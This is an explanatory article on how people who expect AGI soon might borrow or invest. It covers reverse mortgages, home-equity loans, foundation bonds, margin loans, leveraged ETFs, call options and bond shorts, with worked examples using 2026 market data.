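Older homeowners in the US can get a loan close to the ideal one. From the age of 62, they can take out a reverse mortgage, which requires no monthly repayments. The debt and its interest build up until the borrower dies, sells or moves out, and under the main federal programme neither the borrower nor her heirs have to repay more than the house is worth. The lender usually advances well under half the value of the house, because interest will be added to the debt, and the borrower must keep paying property tax and insurance. Nora is 35, so on her own forecast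 AGI will very probably arrive before she is old enough to qualify.

Student loans offer younger people something similar without collateral. If Nora borrowed $20,500 a year for a two-year master's degree, she wouldn't have to pay anything while studying or for six months afterwards. Five years after the first loan, she would still owe slightly more than she had borrowed. But she must spend the money on the degree and on living while she studies, so the loans would suit someone who would enjoy two years at university or could quickly use what she learned there.

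### What people with short timelines have done

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that a low-interest loan was better than a bet. He says short timelines are why his family hasn't paid off its student loans and why he financed his car over the longest period he could get instead of paying cash. He said he hadn't looked into more ambitious borrowing because he was reluctant to do the research, but that he would have taken $10,000 at a low rate if someone had offered it without any effort on his part.

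Both of these choices let him keep his own money for longer, and no new loan officer has to approve his plans for it. Finance companies lent an average of $41,705 for a new car in the second quarter of 2026, over 67 months at 6.3%, according to the Federal Reserve. A buyer who would otherwise have paid cash can spend that $41,705 on other things now, which is more than three times the $13,500 that Nora should borrow in the earlier example, where she spends the whole loan in one year.

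Colbourn could borrow against cryptocurrency despite his irregular income because such loans, like margin loans on shares, require the borrower to pledge assets worth more than the debt.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, goes much further and says he knows of no loan structure that lets people "substantially benefit from predicting doom". He argues that a borrower can't spend the money without losing the means to repay it. Lenders will advance her only a little against her future wages, because she could declare bankruptcy instead of repaying. When Grilo asked for a good overview of the argument, Habryka had trouble finding one to link to.

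Habryka is nearly right about Nora. Her wages are her main asset, and her bank will lend her $50,000 against them, but she must repay most of it before she expects AGI. Her expected gain on the whole loan is at most about $9,100, without accounting for how much harder repayment would be in a year when money is tight.

He is wrong about someone who owns a $500,000 house outright and has a good salary. If she borrows $400,000 against the house at 7.21% and spends it over the next few years, she can still repay the loan because she still owns the house. If AGI hasn't arrived by December 2031 and the house has kept its value, she can sell it, repay the remaining $377,000 and keep more than $100,000 before selling costs. If AGI has killed everyone by then, she will have spent most of her home's value while still living in it.

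In a sense she has only spent her own wealth, which Habryka might say proves his point. But without the loan, she would have had to sell the house and find somewhere else to live. The benefit is large for her, but most people with short timelines can't get it, since many of them are young and rent. It also depends on house prices, because if the house's value fell to $350,000 while she spent the money, she would owe more than she could sell it for.

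### Donors who borrow in order to give sooner

Large institutions can get much closer to Nora's ideal loan than she can. Governments, big companies and rich universities sell bonds that mature in thirty years or more. These bonds are usually unsecured, and the borrower pays only interest until they mature. In 2017, Oxford University borrowed £750 million for a hundred years.

Chow and colleagues suggest that donors with short timelines should borrow while interest rates are low and give the money away immediately, for example to AI safety work. They call this "impatient philanthropy". They argue that a donor who expects AGI soon should discount future money at a higher rate than the market does. The strategy works even if investors never notice that AGI is coming, because the donor has the money from the first day.

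The name reverses economist Philip Trammell's "patient philanthropy". Trammell argues that a donor who cares about people in the distant future as much as people today should be willing to invest for a very long time, because the fund grows in the meantime. If $1 million earns 5% a year after inflation, it becomes about $11.5 million in fifty years, and the donor can do far more good with it.

Now suppose, as Nora believes, that there is a 13% chance each year that AGI will arrive and leave the donor with nothing useful to fund. After five years the $1 million has grown to $1.28 million, but there is a 50% chance that it is too late to give, so the fund is worth $640,000 on average. After fifty years the average is about $11,000, because it would almost certainly be too late.

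Waiting is better only if the yearly chance of being too late is below about 4.8%. The forecasts of the experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute imply roughly 2% a year, and if they are correct, Trammell's patient donor is right to wait. Donors who agree completely about ethics can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about when AGI will arrive. Chow and colleagues add that the two arguments aren't exact opposites. Trammell's paper also considers how donors respond strategically to one another, and it takes interest rates as given, whereas Chow and colleagues ask how beliefs about AI should change those rates.

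Giving sooner also makes sense only if there is something worth funding now. In the exchange with Habryka, one participant thought loans would achieve little because even people with short timelines can't find enough good places to donate.

### The Ford Foundation's bonds

In June 2020 the Ford Foundation (2020) borrowed $1 billion to increase its grants during the pandemic. It sold $300 million of bonds due in 2050 at a fixed 2.415% and $700 million due in 2070 at a fixed 2.815%. Bonds like these are normally unsecured, and the issuer repays the principal in one sum at maturity. Ford therefore pays about $27 million a year in interest and will still owe the full $1 billion in 2049. If inflation averages 3%, the $700 million it repays in 2070 will be worth about $160 million in 2020 dollars.

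Ford planned to increase its grants from $600 million a year to more than $1.1 billion in each of 2020 and 2021. Two years after borrowing, it had spent more than 90% of the money. Ford explained at the time that foundations had borrowed for buildings before, but seldom to make grants. Several others also borrowed to make grants during the pandemic. The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed eight foundations that raised about $2.9 billion in total in 2020 and 2021, including $700 million by Rockefeller and $300 million by Mellon.

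Ford's bonds are a precedent for borrowing to give sooner. Investors were willing to lend the charity money for fifty years so that it could give the money away within about two, and they placed far more orders than Ford could fill. The bonds have nearly all the features Nora wants in a loan.

But Ford borrowed to help struggling charities without selling investments in a volatile market, and its endowment was $16 billion, sixteen times what it borrowed. The bonds received the highest credit rating, and investors could reasonably expect the foundation to exist in 2070. Lenders offer the lowest long-term rates to institutions that plan to last indefinitely. If a foundation announced that it expected AGI by 2031 and planned to spend its whole endowment before then, investors would demand much more interest or refuse to lend.

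A foundation with short timelines could still borrow a modest amount and keep the rest of its endowment invested, as Ford did. It would have to pay much more than Ford did in 2020, since the US government itself now pays about 5.1% to borrow for ten years. Suppose the foundation could sell fifty-year bonds at 6% and inflation is 3%. Trustees who shared Nora's beliefs would expect to repay about 33 cents in today's money for every dollar they gave away now. Trustees who believed the Forecasting Research Institute's experts would expect to repay about $1.14.

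## Borrowing to invest: margin calls, leveraged funds and options

Nora can also borrow from a stockbroker, who will lend more readily than a bank because the broker holds the shares she buys as collateral. If she thinks AI shares will rise sharply, she can use the loan to buy more of them than her $60,000 would pay for. The loan has no instalments or fixed repayment date. The broker adds interest to the debt, and she can repay when she sells. These terms suit someone with short timelines very well, but the broker can force her to repay early, usually just after prices have fallen.

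### A margin loan step by step

Nora first opens a margin account. She must deposit $2,000 or the full price of the shares, whichever is less, and may then borrow up to half the price of what she buys, according to *Investor Bulletin Understanding Margin Accounts*, a guide from the US securities regulator. Her $60,000 can therefore buy at most $120,000 of shares, which is 2x leverage.

For as long as she holds the shares, her equity (their value minus her debt) must also stay above a set fraction of their value. The *Margin Guide* from Firstrade, an online broker, gives this maintenance requirement as 25% for ordinary shares and more for some others. Brokers can set stricter requirements, and often ask for 30% or 40%.

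Suppose she puts in $100 and borrows $100 to buy $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 20%, they are worth $160 and her equity is $60, or 37.5% of their value. If they fall by a third, they are worth $133 and her equity is $33, or 25%. Any further fall brings either a margin call, in which the broker demands more money, or a forced sale. If they fall by 50%, they are worth the $100 she owes, so she has lost all her own money.

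With leverage L and a maintenance requirement m, a margin call comes when the investments fall in value by 1 − (1 − 1/L) / (1 − m). At 2x leverage with a 40% requirement, a fall of only 17% triggers the call.

Her leverage also rises as prices fall. When the call comes, she holds $133 of shares with $33 of her own money, so she is at 4x, and another 10% fall would cost her 40% of what she has left. If she sells only enough shares to get back to 25% equity, she is still at 4x, and the next fall in prices triggers another call.

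She may not get the chance to respond. Brokers must give customers FINRA's *2264. Margin Disclosure Statement*, which warns that the firm can sell their assets without contacting them, sell assets in their other accounts at the firm, and pursue them for any shortfall. The securities regulator's *Margin Call* adds that the broker chooses which shares to sell, may sell before a deadline it has set, and may change the threshold at any time.

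### How far AI shares have fallen

The table shows what a 2x investor would have had left of each $100 of her own money if she had bought at the peak and her broker had not sold her holdings. It ignores interest. A negative number is money she would still owe.

| Shares | Period | Fall | Left from $100 at 2x | Margin call at 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | October to December 2018 | 56% | −$12 | Yes |
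| Meta | September 2021 to November 2022 | 77% | −$54 | Yes |
| Nvidia | November 2021 to October 2022 | 66% | −$32 | Yes |
| Nvidia | January to April 2025 | 37% | $26 | Yes |
| Nvidia | 6 October to 20 November 2026 | 47.5% | $5 | Yes |
| Nasdaq Composite | 6 October to 20 November 2026 | 17.9% | $64 | No |
| S&P 500 | 6 October to 20 November 2026 | 11.6% | $77 | No |

The 2026 figures come from Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). Suppose Nora had bought $120,000 of Nvidia shares at their peak on 6 October, half of it with borrowed money. By Thursday 19 November the shares were about 39% below the peak, so her broker could already have sold them. If it hadn't, the further 14% fall on Friday would have left her with about $3,000 of her original $60,000.

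The following Monday, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive and its shares rose 31.5%, as the Associated Press reported in *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). If Nora had somehow kept all her shares, she would have had about $22,800 that evening. If her broker had sold everything on Friday, she would have had $3,000 and no shares. An investor who had put $60,000 into Nvidia without borrowing would have had about $41,400.

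Investors had worried that AI companies couldn't keep spending so heavily, and a scandal had forced Huang out. But demand for Nvidia's chips was enormous, and the company had just raised its revenue outlook. Its quarterly revenue was up 103% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). Nora could have been right about AI progress and chip sales and still lost 95% of her money in six and a half weeks.

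Being right over several years wouldn't have protected a borrower either. Someone who bought Nvidia in November 2021 without borrowing had more than four times their money in late November 2026, even after the crash. An investor who bought on the same day with 2x leverage would have faced a margin call within months, and by October 2022 their shares would have been worth less than the original debt.

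The purchase date can matter as much as the forecast. The LessWrong commenter who considered buying Nvidia in 2020, when it was worth about $360 billion, would have avoided a margin call in 2022 if they had bought then, even with 2x leverage and a 25% maintenance requirement. At its low that October, the company was worth roughly $280 billion, 22% less than at purchase.

### How much leverage is too much?

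Even without margin calls, borrowing more eventually reduces an investor's long-run growth. Suppose a share rises 10% one year and falls 10% the next. An investor without leverage ends with 99% of her money. With 2x leverage she gains 20% and then loses 20%, ending with 96%, and with 3x she ends with 91%. These losses of 1%, 4% and 9%, known as volatility drag, grow with the square of her leverage.

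If she keeps her leverage constant by buying after rises and selling after falls, her long-run growth rate is

r + L(μ − r) − L²σ²/2

Here r is the interest rate she pays, μ is the average return on the shares, and σ is their volatility, the standard deviation of their yearly returns. This σ has nothing to do with the one that measured marginal utility in the earlier calculations. The middle term is her gain from leverage and the last is volatility drag. Growth is highest when

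L = (μ − r) / σ²

This is the Kelly fraction, named after the physicist John Kelly, who worked out a rule for gamblers in 1956. A fraction above 1 means borrowing, and a fraction below 1 means keeping some money out of the market. At twice the Kelly fraction, the investor's money grows no faster than r, despite the risk she takes.

The US government was paying 5.08% to borrow for ten years on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), so suppose a broker charges 6%. The other inputs below are illustrative, and all rates compound continuously.

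| Investment and beliefs | Average return | Volatility | Kelly fraction | Growth without leverage | Growth at 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad index, ordinary | 9.5% | 18% | 1.1 | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| Broad index, believer | 20% | 18% | 4.3 | 18.4% | 27.5% |
| One AI share, ordinary | 12% | 50% | 0.2 | −0.5% | −32.0% |
| One AI share, believer | 40% | 50% | 1.4 | 27.5% | 24.0% |

An investor with ordinary expectations has almost no reason to borrow to buy the index, and should put only about a quarter of her money into the AI share. Even an investor who correctly expects the AI share to return 40% a year does worse with 2x leverage than with none. She would need to expect 56% for 2x to be the best choice. If she expected 40% and therefore chose 1.4x, but the true figure was 12%, she would lose about 9% a year.

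The believer has a much stronger case for borrowing to buy an index, but 4.3x is too much leverage to recommend. The broker wouldn't allow it, and a 23% fall would wipe her out. The 4.3x figure also assumes that volatility stays at 18%. The VIX, a measure of the volatility investors expect over the next month, was 26.62 on 23 November, even after falling nearly 26% in a day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). At that level of volatility, the figure drops to 2.0x.

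The formula also assumes that prices move in small steps, which fits badly with a belief in AGI. Suppose Nora expects ordinary index returns, plus a 13% chance each year that AGI arrives and triples the market almost at once. The general form of Kelly's rule, which maximises the average logarithm of her wealth, gives a leverage of 2.5. If there is also a 2% chance each year that the market halves overnight, the leverage falls to 1.6, because at 2x or more a single crash would ruin her. If half the AGI arrivals kill everyone instead of tripling the market, the leverage falls again, to 1.3.

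So Nora's beliefs justify some borrowing to invest, even with a chance of a crash. At 1.3x, she would borrow $18,000 against her $60,000, though a broker would let her borrow $60,000. Many investors who use Kelly's rule also halve its answer, because they know their estimates of average returns are poor. Half of 1.3 is 0.65, and anything below 1 means no borrowing.

### Funds that reset every day

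An investor can avoid margin calls by buying a leveraged fund, which does the borrowing itself, usually through contracts with banks. A 2x fund aims to earn twice the daily return of a share or index. To do this, it must buy more at the end of a day when the price rises and sell when it falls.

If a share falls from $100 to $90 and recovers to $100 the next day, its owner has lost nothing. A 2x fund that also starts at $100 falls 20% to $80, then gains 22.2% and reaches only $97.78. The share has to rise above $100 for the fund to recover its loss, and the fund loses a little more each time the share falls and recovers like this.

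*Nvidia's Selloff Put Two Bullish 2× ETFs to the Test* (Mauck, 2026) compared two 2x funds with Nvidia stock over several periods ending on 12 November. The funds' results were nearly identical, and the table gives those of the GraniteShares fund.

| Period | Nvidia | 2x fund | Twice Nvidia's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | −4.34% | −8.97% | −8.68% |
| One month | −27.28% | −49.23% | −54.56% |
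| Year to date | −10.68% | −36.70% | −21.36% |
| One year | −14.04% | −42.99% | −28.08% |

Over the month, the fund lost less than twice as much as Nvidia because the shares fell fairly steadily and the fund kept reducing its holdings on the way down. Over the year to date, the shares swung up and down, and the fund lost more than three times as much as Nvidia. If the shares had fallen 10.68% smoothly, the fund would have lost only about 20%. Most of the remaining loss came from the swings, which were about what one would expect from a share with 45% volatility, and the rest came from interest and fees. The fund charges 1.64% a year (FitzGerald, 2026, *Eric Balchunas Says Dip Buyers Keep Piling Into an Nvidia Fund*).

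Yet a leveraged fund can do very well in a long boom. FitzGerald notes that the GraniteShares fund was up 1,196% since December 2022, or about thirteenfold, while Nvidia had risen roughly ninefold. The fund's investors earned more than Nvidia's shareholders, but not much more given the risk they took.

Daily resetting would have helped Nora in the autumn crash. From Nvidia's peak to 20 November, a 2x fund must have lost at least 72%, which would have left her with at most $16,500 of her $60,000. That is still better than the $3,000 in the margin account, and no broker could have forced her to sell before Monday's recovery. She also could not have lost more than she put in.

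A 2x fund still loses everything if the share falls 50% in a day, and a 3x fund if it falls by a third. No AI giant fell that far in a day during the autumn, but Nvidia's rebound nearly wiped out some funds betting against it. Hedgeweek's *Nvidia rally triggers losses of up to 92% for leveraged short funds* reports that a US fund designed to earn twice the opposite of Nvidia's daily return lost 63% on 23 November, and a European 3x version lost 92%. A stop-loss feature kept the European fund from losing everything. US regulators have resisted approving new funds with more than 2x leverage on a single share.

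A small fund may also close before AGI arrives. In October, Leverage Shares announced that it would shut 13 leveraged funds, each tied to a single company's shares, because they hadn't attracted enough money, according to Mauck's *Leverage Shares Is Shutting Down 13 Single-Stock Leveraged ETFs* (2026). Investors in a closing fund get the value of their holdings in cash and have to reinvest elsewhere if they still expect the shares to rise.

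### Call options

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share or fund at a fixed price, the strike, until a set expiry date. She pays a premium upfront for this right. If the price ends up above the strike, she gains the difference, and if it doesn't, she loses only the premium. Because the premium is much smaller than the price of the shares, the option works like leverage, but a fall in the market can't trigger a margin call.

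Some people with short timelines have bought "out of the money" calls, with strikes far above the current price. These calls cost little and pay a lot if the market rises sharply. In 2024 a LessWrong user described buying two- and three-year calls on broad US share indexes and on chipmakers. He argued that the professionals who price options assume an index will never double in a year, and so sell index calls too cheaply. He preferred options to more heavily leveraged contracts because he could lose only the premium if his timing was wrong.

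One of his readers looked up prices for calls on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index. QQQ was trading at $481.48 at the time, and the calls expire on 15 January 2027. The table compares those prices with what the calls would have paid if exercised on 20 October or 4 December 2026. QQQ's price, estimated from the index, was about $722 on the first date and $653 on the second.

| Strike | Premium in 2024 | QQQ price needed to break even | Payoff on 20 October 2026 | Payoff on 4 December 2026 |
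|---|---|---|---|---|
| $485 | $77.40 | $562 | $237 | $168 |
| $675 | $14.00 | $689 | $47 | $0 |
| $700 | $10.50 | $711 | $22 | $0 |

QQQ rose by about 36% over this period. Someone who bought the $485 call in 2024 and still held it in December had more than doubled their money. The buyer of the $675 call had more than tripled their money by October, but will lose the whole premium if QQQ stays at $653 until 15 January. This buyer was right that AI would lift technology shares, but to profit they still needed a larger rise or the luck to sell in October.

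The LessWrong user's three-year calls are in a similar position. One has a $750 strike on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades at about a tenth of the index's level. SPY was roughly $22 above the strike on 20 October. On 4 December the index closed at 7,301.65, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026), which put SPY about $22 below the strike. QQQ was still about $13 above the $640 strike of his call on that fund. Within months of starting, he reported that his basket had doubled in value, so his return depends heavily on when he sold.

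Another forum user proposed buying S&P 500 call options with a strike price of 10,000 and expiry in December 2029. They cost $78 per unit of the index and would pay $10,000 per unit if the index reached 20,000. A standard contract covers 100 units, so the smallest purchase was $7,800. He wanted to own something that would be valuable after AGI, but didn't want to invest directly in AI companies because he thought their work was dangerous.

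The index must still rise 37% from its December 2026 level before exercising this call would pay anything. But the call has three years left, and on standard assumptions with volatility of 16% it is now worth about $300, nearly four times what it cost. If the index stayed where it is, the call would be worth about $140 after one year, $25 after two and nothing at expiry. Nora would lose money to this time decay every year that AGI did not arrive.

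The 2029 expiry is also early for her, since she forecasts only about a 34% chance of AGI by then. She could still profit before AGI arrives if other investors began to expect it and bid up shares, which was the LessWrong user's reason for buying early. If they didn't, she would have to pay a new premium for a later expiry.

One reader of a similar discussion pointed to research from 2013 suggesting that long-dated calls far out of the money lose money on average, perhaps because gamblers overpay for them. The LessWrong user thinks the professionals underprice them. Two years of gains during an AI boom don't show who is right, since almost any leveraged bet on technology shares would have made money by October 2026. Still, if Nora put $3,000 into such calls and left her other $57,000 alone, she could lose at most 5% of her savings on them.

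### Keeping the shares and spending the money

A reader suggested that Greg Colbourn use 2x leverage to free half his savings for spending. Colbourn replied that he would risk a margin call if the market fell 50%, and that the fees could be high. He also wondered why he had hardly heard of anyone doing this if it was such a good idea.

Colbourn understated the plan's risk, since a fall of a third is enough to trigger a margin call at 2x leverage. But an investor who spends less than half her savings is much safer. The table shows Nora's choices if she spends part of her $60,000 and borrows to keep $60,000 in her index fund.

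| Amount spent | Leverage | Fall that brings a call at 25% maintenance | Fall that brings a call at 40% maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.2x | 78% | 72% |
| $20,000 | 1.5x | 56% | 44% |
| $30,000 | 2x | 33% | 17% |

The S&P 500 fell 57% between 2007 and 2009, its worst fall since the 1930s. A $10,000 margin loan would not have triggered a margin call during that fall, even with a 40% maintenance requirement, although the debt grows as the broker adds interest.

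For Nora this is much better than the bank's offer. Suppose the broker charges 7%, inflation is 3%, and she plans to repay in ten years. With a 25% chance that AGI won't have arrived by then, her expected cost is about $3,700 for every $10,000 she borrows, compared with $8,200 for the bank loan. The broker won't ask about her salary, so this kind of loan could also work for someone like Colbourn, who has assets but no regular income. But the broker can change the interest rate, and she could lose her job in the same crash that brings the margin call.

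### Mild leverage, with or without AGI

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the economics of advanced AI, says he knows many investors who expect AGI soon and are betting on it. He says they mostly buy AI shares, and are also more attracted than other people to cheap 30-year mortgages and "similar sources of mild cheap leverage". They give weight to scenarios in which AGI arrives and property rights survive, so they want to own assets when that happens.

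A mortgage suits these investors because the lender can't demand more money when house prices fall, as long as the borrower keeps up the payments. An investor who took a larger mortgage than she needed and left her savings in shares could have kept those shares through the autumn of 2026. Shulman was describing people he knows, and their success during a boom in AI shares doesn't show that the strategy is safe.

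Economists have also made a case for mild leverage unrelated to AI. Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff argued in 2008 that young people should borrow to buy shares, with leverage of up to 2x, and reduce that leverage as they age. Most workers own few shares when they are young and many when they are old, so their retirement depends mainly on market returns in the last ten or fifteen years of their careers. By borrowing early, they can spread the risk more evenly over their lives.

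The argument treats future savings as wealth the worker already has. Suppose Nora will save $10,000 a year for the next thirty years. At a real interest rate of 3%, those savings are worth about $196,000 today, which brings her total wealth, including her fund, to $256,000. If she wants half her lifetime wealth in shares, she should own $128,000 of them now, a little over twice the value of her fund. Using US data back to 1871, Ayres and Nalebuff found that borrowing when young gave average retirement wealth 19% higher than holding only shares throughout, and 90% higher than a typical fund that shifts from shares to bonds with age.

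Some critics object to the costs. Ordinary investors pay more to borrow than the government does, and judging by the numbers above, this can remove nearly all the benefit. Others doubt that a young worker who has just lost most of her savings will borrow again, as the strategy requires. Ayres and Nalebuff themselves advise against the strategy for people with credit card debt and for people whose pay rises and falls with the market.

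Another objection concerns wages. Luca Benzoni, Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Robert Goldstein argued in 2007 that pay and company profits move together over the long run, even if they don't from year to year. If so, a young worker's future salary behaves more like a share than a bond, and she already carries so much market risk that she should own few shares or none.

AGI could break this link, since profits might rise sharply while wages disappeared. That gives Nora a reason to own AI shares as insurance but undermines the argument for borrowing to buy them. If there is a 13% chance each year that AGI ends her career, her future savings are worth about $54,000 today rather than $196,000. Half her lifetime wealth is then $57,000, which her $60,000 fund already covers without a loan.

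## Fixed-rate debt and bets that interest rates will rise

If investors came to share Nora's beliefs, interest rates would rise. She would keep paying the same rate on a fixed-rate loan until she repaid it, but her lender would raise the rate on a floating-rate loan.

Suppose she takes out the $400,000 thirty-year mortgage at 7.21%, and real interest rates jump the next day while inflation stays the same. The table uses rises of 3 and 13 percentage points. Chow and colleagues' model predicted a rise of about 3 points if investors adopted Cotra's forecast, and 13 points if they thought as Nora does.

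| Rise in real rates | Monthly payment, fixed | Monthly payment, floating | What an investor would pay for the fixed-rate debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,718 | $2,718 | $400,000 |
| 3 points | $2,718 | $3,573 | $304,000 |
| 13 points | $2,718 | $6,753 | $161,000 |

After a 3-point rise in rates, a new $400,000 mortgage would pay its lender $3,573 a month, so Nora's payments of $2,718 a month would be worth only $304,000. The $96,000 difference is her gain and her lender's loss. Danish homeowners can collect such a gain at once by buying back their debt at its market price, but American lenders rarely allow this. Nora gets hers gradually, by still paying 7.21% on the mortgage while any savings she has earn more than they used to. If rates fall instead, she can usually refinance, so she stands to gain more from a rise than she would lose from a fall.

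However, higher rates would probably lower the price of her house. If she bought it only to get the mortgage, she might lose as much on the house as she gained on the debt. The gain also depends on the debt having a long maturity. A 3-point rise would be worth only about $3,400 to her on the bank's five-year loan of $50,000.

*How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, a 2023 discussion between Oliver Habryka and three people with experience in finance, covers both sides of this. One participant called long-term fixed-rate debt "amazing" if AI makes interest rates soar. One of the three, the writer and former trader Zvi Mowshowitz, had fixed a thirty-year mortgage at 2.5% in 2021. At that rate, a $400,000 loan costs about $1,580 a month, well over $1,000 less than Nora would pay. He says the deal was absurdly good even without AI, which only made him keener to borrow more.

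Another participant warned about margin loans, which have floating rates. If interest reached 50%, an investor with 2x leverage would lose half her own money to interest every year unless her shares rose. Much smaller increases would also hurt Nora. If she borrowed $10,000 from her broker and repaid it all in December 2031, she would owe about $14,000 at 7% interest and about $24,900 at 20%. Given her 50% chance of having to repay, her expected cost in today's money would rise from about $6,000 to $10,700, which is more than she borrowed. Her worst case is that rates rise sharply because investors come to expect AGI, but AGI doesn't arrive.

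### Inflation and deflation

A fixed-rate loan fixes the number of dollars Nora owes, but not what those dollars can buy. AGI could raise or lower prices. Companies might bid up the price of chips, electricity and construction long before AI made other things cheaper, or a government might print money to support people who lost their jobs. But AI could also make many goods and services much cheaper to produce, and unemployed people would spend less.

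| Inflation over the next ten years | Real interest rate on a 7.21% mortgage | What her $2,718 payment will be worth in ten years, in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | −2.5% | $1,050 |
| 3% a year | 4.1% | $2,020 |
| −3% a year | 10.5% | $3,690 |

High inflation would make her debt much easier to repay, provided her salary rose with prices. Deflation would increase the debt's real value, but how much that hurt her would depend on why prices fell. If AI lowered prices while her salary held up, she could still make the payments easily. If prices fell because AI had put millions of people out of work, she might owe more in real terms just as she lost her income. Refinancing at a lower rate would help, but a lender would want proof of a salary.

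Central banks would try to prevent both outcomes, and nobody knows how well they would manage during an AI boom. A borrower who is confident that AGI will raise real interest rates should therefore be much less confident about the real cost of her own debt.

### Betting against government bonds

Chow and colleagues proposed a way to profit from rising rates without taking out a loan. An investor who thinks markets are wrong about AGI can short long-dated government bonds by borrowing and selling them, then buying them back later, at a lower price if she is right. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly that he was short 30-year government bonds.

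Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more than old ones. A bond's duration, measured in years, is roughly the percentage its price loses when rates rise by one point. LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term inflation-linked US bonds, had a duration of 20 years, so a 3-point rise would cut its price by about 20 × 3 = 60%. Someone who had shorted $10,000 of it could buy it back for $4,000 and keep $6,000 before costs.

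This first-order estimate is too high for a rise this large. As rates rise, the bond's most distant payments make up less of its price, so each further point lowers the price by less. A new 30-year inflation-linked bond paying 2.96% has a duration of 19.7 years. For a 3-point rise, the rule gives a loss of 59%, but discounting the bond's payments at the new rate gives 41%.

Chow and colleagues also named three funds that do the shorting for the investor. Each aims to deliver the opposite of the daily return on US government bonds with more than 20 years to run, multiplied by one (TBF), two (TBT) or three (TTT). They used a duration of 18 years, at which a 3-percentage-point rise in interest rates would earn TTT's owners 18 × 3 × 3 = 162%. The duration has since fallen to 15.6 years, according to ProShares' *Short 20+ Year Treasury*, so the same rise would earn them 140%.

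All three funds short ordinary bonds, so they are also bets on inflation. If AI raised real rates by two points but led investors to expect two points less inflation, the funds would gain almost nothing. A central bank could also hold yields down by buying bonds.

Shorting a bond is like taking out a long fixed-rate loan at the government's own interest rate, except that the short seller can't spend the proceeds. Her broker holds them as security and may demand more money if bond prices rise. So she benefits only if rates rise while she can still use the money. A mortgage gives Nora the same bet on a larger scale. If rates rose 3 points, the bonds that TBF bets against would lose roughly 35% of their value, so she would need about $270,000 in the fund to match the $96,000 gain on her $400,000 mortgage.

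### What happened to the trade

Chow and colleagues published their argument in January 2023, when the 30-year real yield averaged 1.42%, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The yield rose to 2.48% in October 2023, fell to 1.93% by September 2024, and had risen to 2.73% by May 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026) lists it at 2.96% on 4 August, and an auction later that month produced the highest yield on these bonds in nearly 25 years.

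The table compares these yields with the returns on TBT, which come from Total Real Returns (2026).

| Period | 30-year real yield at the end of the period | Return on TBT |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.40% | +93.3% |
| 2023 | 1.95% | −2.4% |
| 2024 | 2.31% | +27.7% |
| 2025 | 2.58% | −1.5% |
| 2026 to August | 2.96% | +9.3% |

The yields are monthly averages for December, except the last. The fund's best year by far came just before Chow and colleagues recommended it. $100 invested in it at the start of 2023 had grown to about $134 by 28 August 2026. The same amount in Treasury bills, which carry almost no risk, would have grown to roughly $118. The S&P 500, with dividends included, had about doubled by early December, even after the autumn crash. So far, AI shares have earned more than interest-rate bets, as Carl Shulman's investor friends expected.

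TBT lost money in both 2023 and 2025 even though real yields rose, partly because it shorts ordinary bonds and partly because of the cost of holding the position. A short seller pays the interest on the bonds she borrowed, but earns interest on her own cash and on the proceeds of the sale. At August's rates, with 30-year bonds yielding 5.2% and Treasury bills 3.7%, if yields never moved, TBF would earn about 1.3% a year, TBT would earn nothing, and TTT would lose nearly 2%. These figures are after annual fees of 0.95% for TBF, 0.93% for TBT according to ProShares' *UltraShort 20+ Year Treasury*, and 1.13% for TTT according to Pensions & Investments' *TTT* (2026).

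Daily resetting adds a further cost, which is higher for funds that bet against an asset. If bonds rise 10% one day and return to their starting price the next, a fund that holds bonds with 2x leverage loses 1.8%, while TBT loses 5.5%. Over the three years to late summer 2026, TBT returned 8.8% a year and TBF 7.0%, so doubling the bet earned investors little extra. The costs add up over longer periods. TBT lost 84% between May 2008 and August 2026, even though 30-year bond yields ended the period higher.

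Shorting LTPZ directly avoids the daily reset, but the investor has to pay to borrow the shares. One investor who looked into this found fees of 4% to 6.4% a year, enough to offset most of a slow gain.

Timing also mattered a great deal. TBT lost about 7% in the year to late August 2024. In the 2023 discussion, one participant had warned that rates might fall for several years before they rose, so an investor who was eventually right would have no money left to profit from it. The gains in 2026 were also unsteady. The ordinary 30-year yield rose from 4.63% in February to 5.66% on 5 October, then fell to 5.30% by 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). If expected inflation hadn't changed since August, the real yield on that date would have been about 3.1%. TBT closed at $38.48 on 30 November, 12% below its high for the year, according to Stock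 Analysis' *ProShares UltraShort 20+ Year Treasury (TBT)* (2026).

### Why the gain doesn't settle the argument

Real yields have more than doubled since January 2023. Chow and colleagues said they would rise if investors came to expect AGI. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that this year's rise in 10-year yields was mostly in real rates rather than expected inflation. But Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) gives more ordinary explanations, attributing the 2026 rise mostly to the inflation shock from the war in Iran and to heavier borrowing by governments and companies.

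Some of those companies are borrowing to build data centres, so AI may well be contributing to higher rates. But borrowing to buy chips can raise rates even if nobody expects AGI to kill them or make them very rich. People who short bonds profit from higher rates whatever the cause, so their profit is very little evidence about when AGI will arrive.

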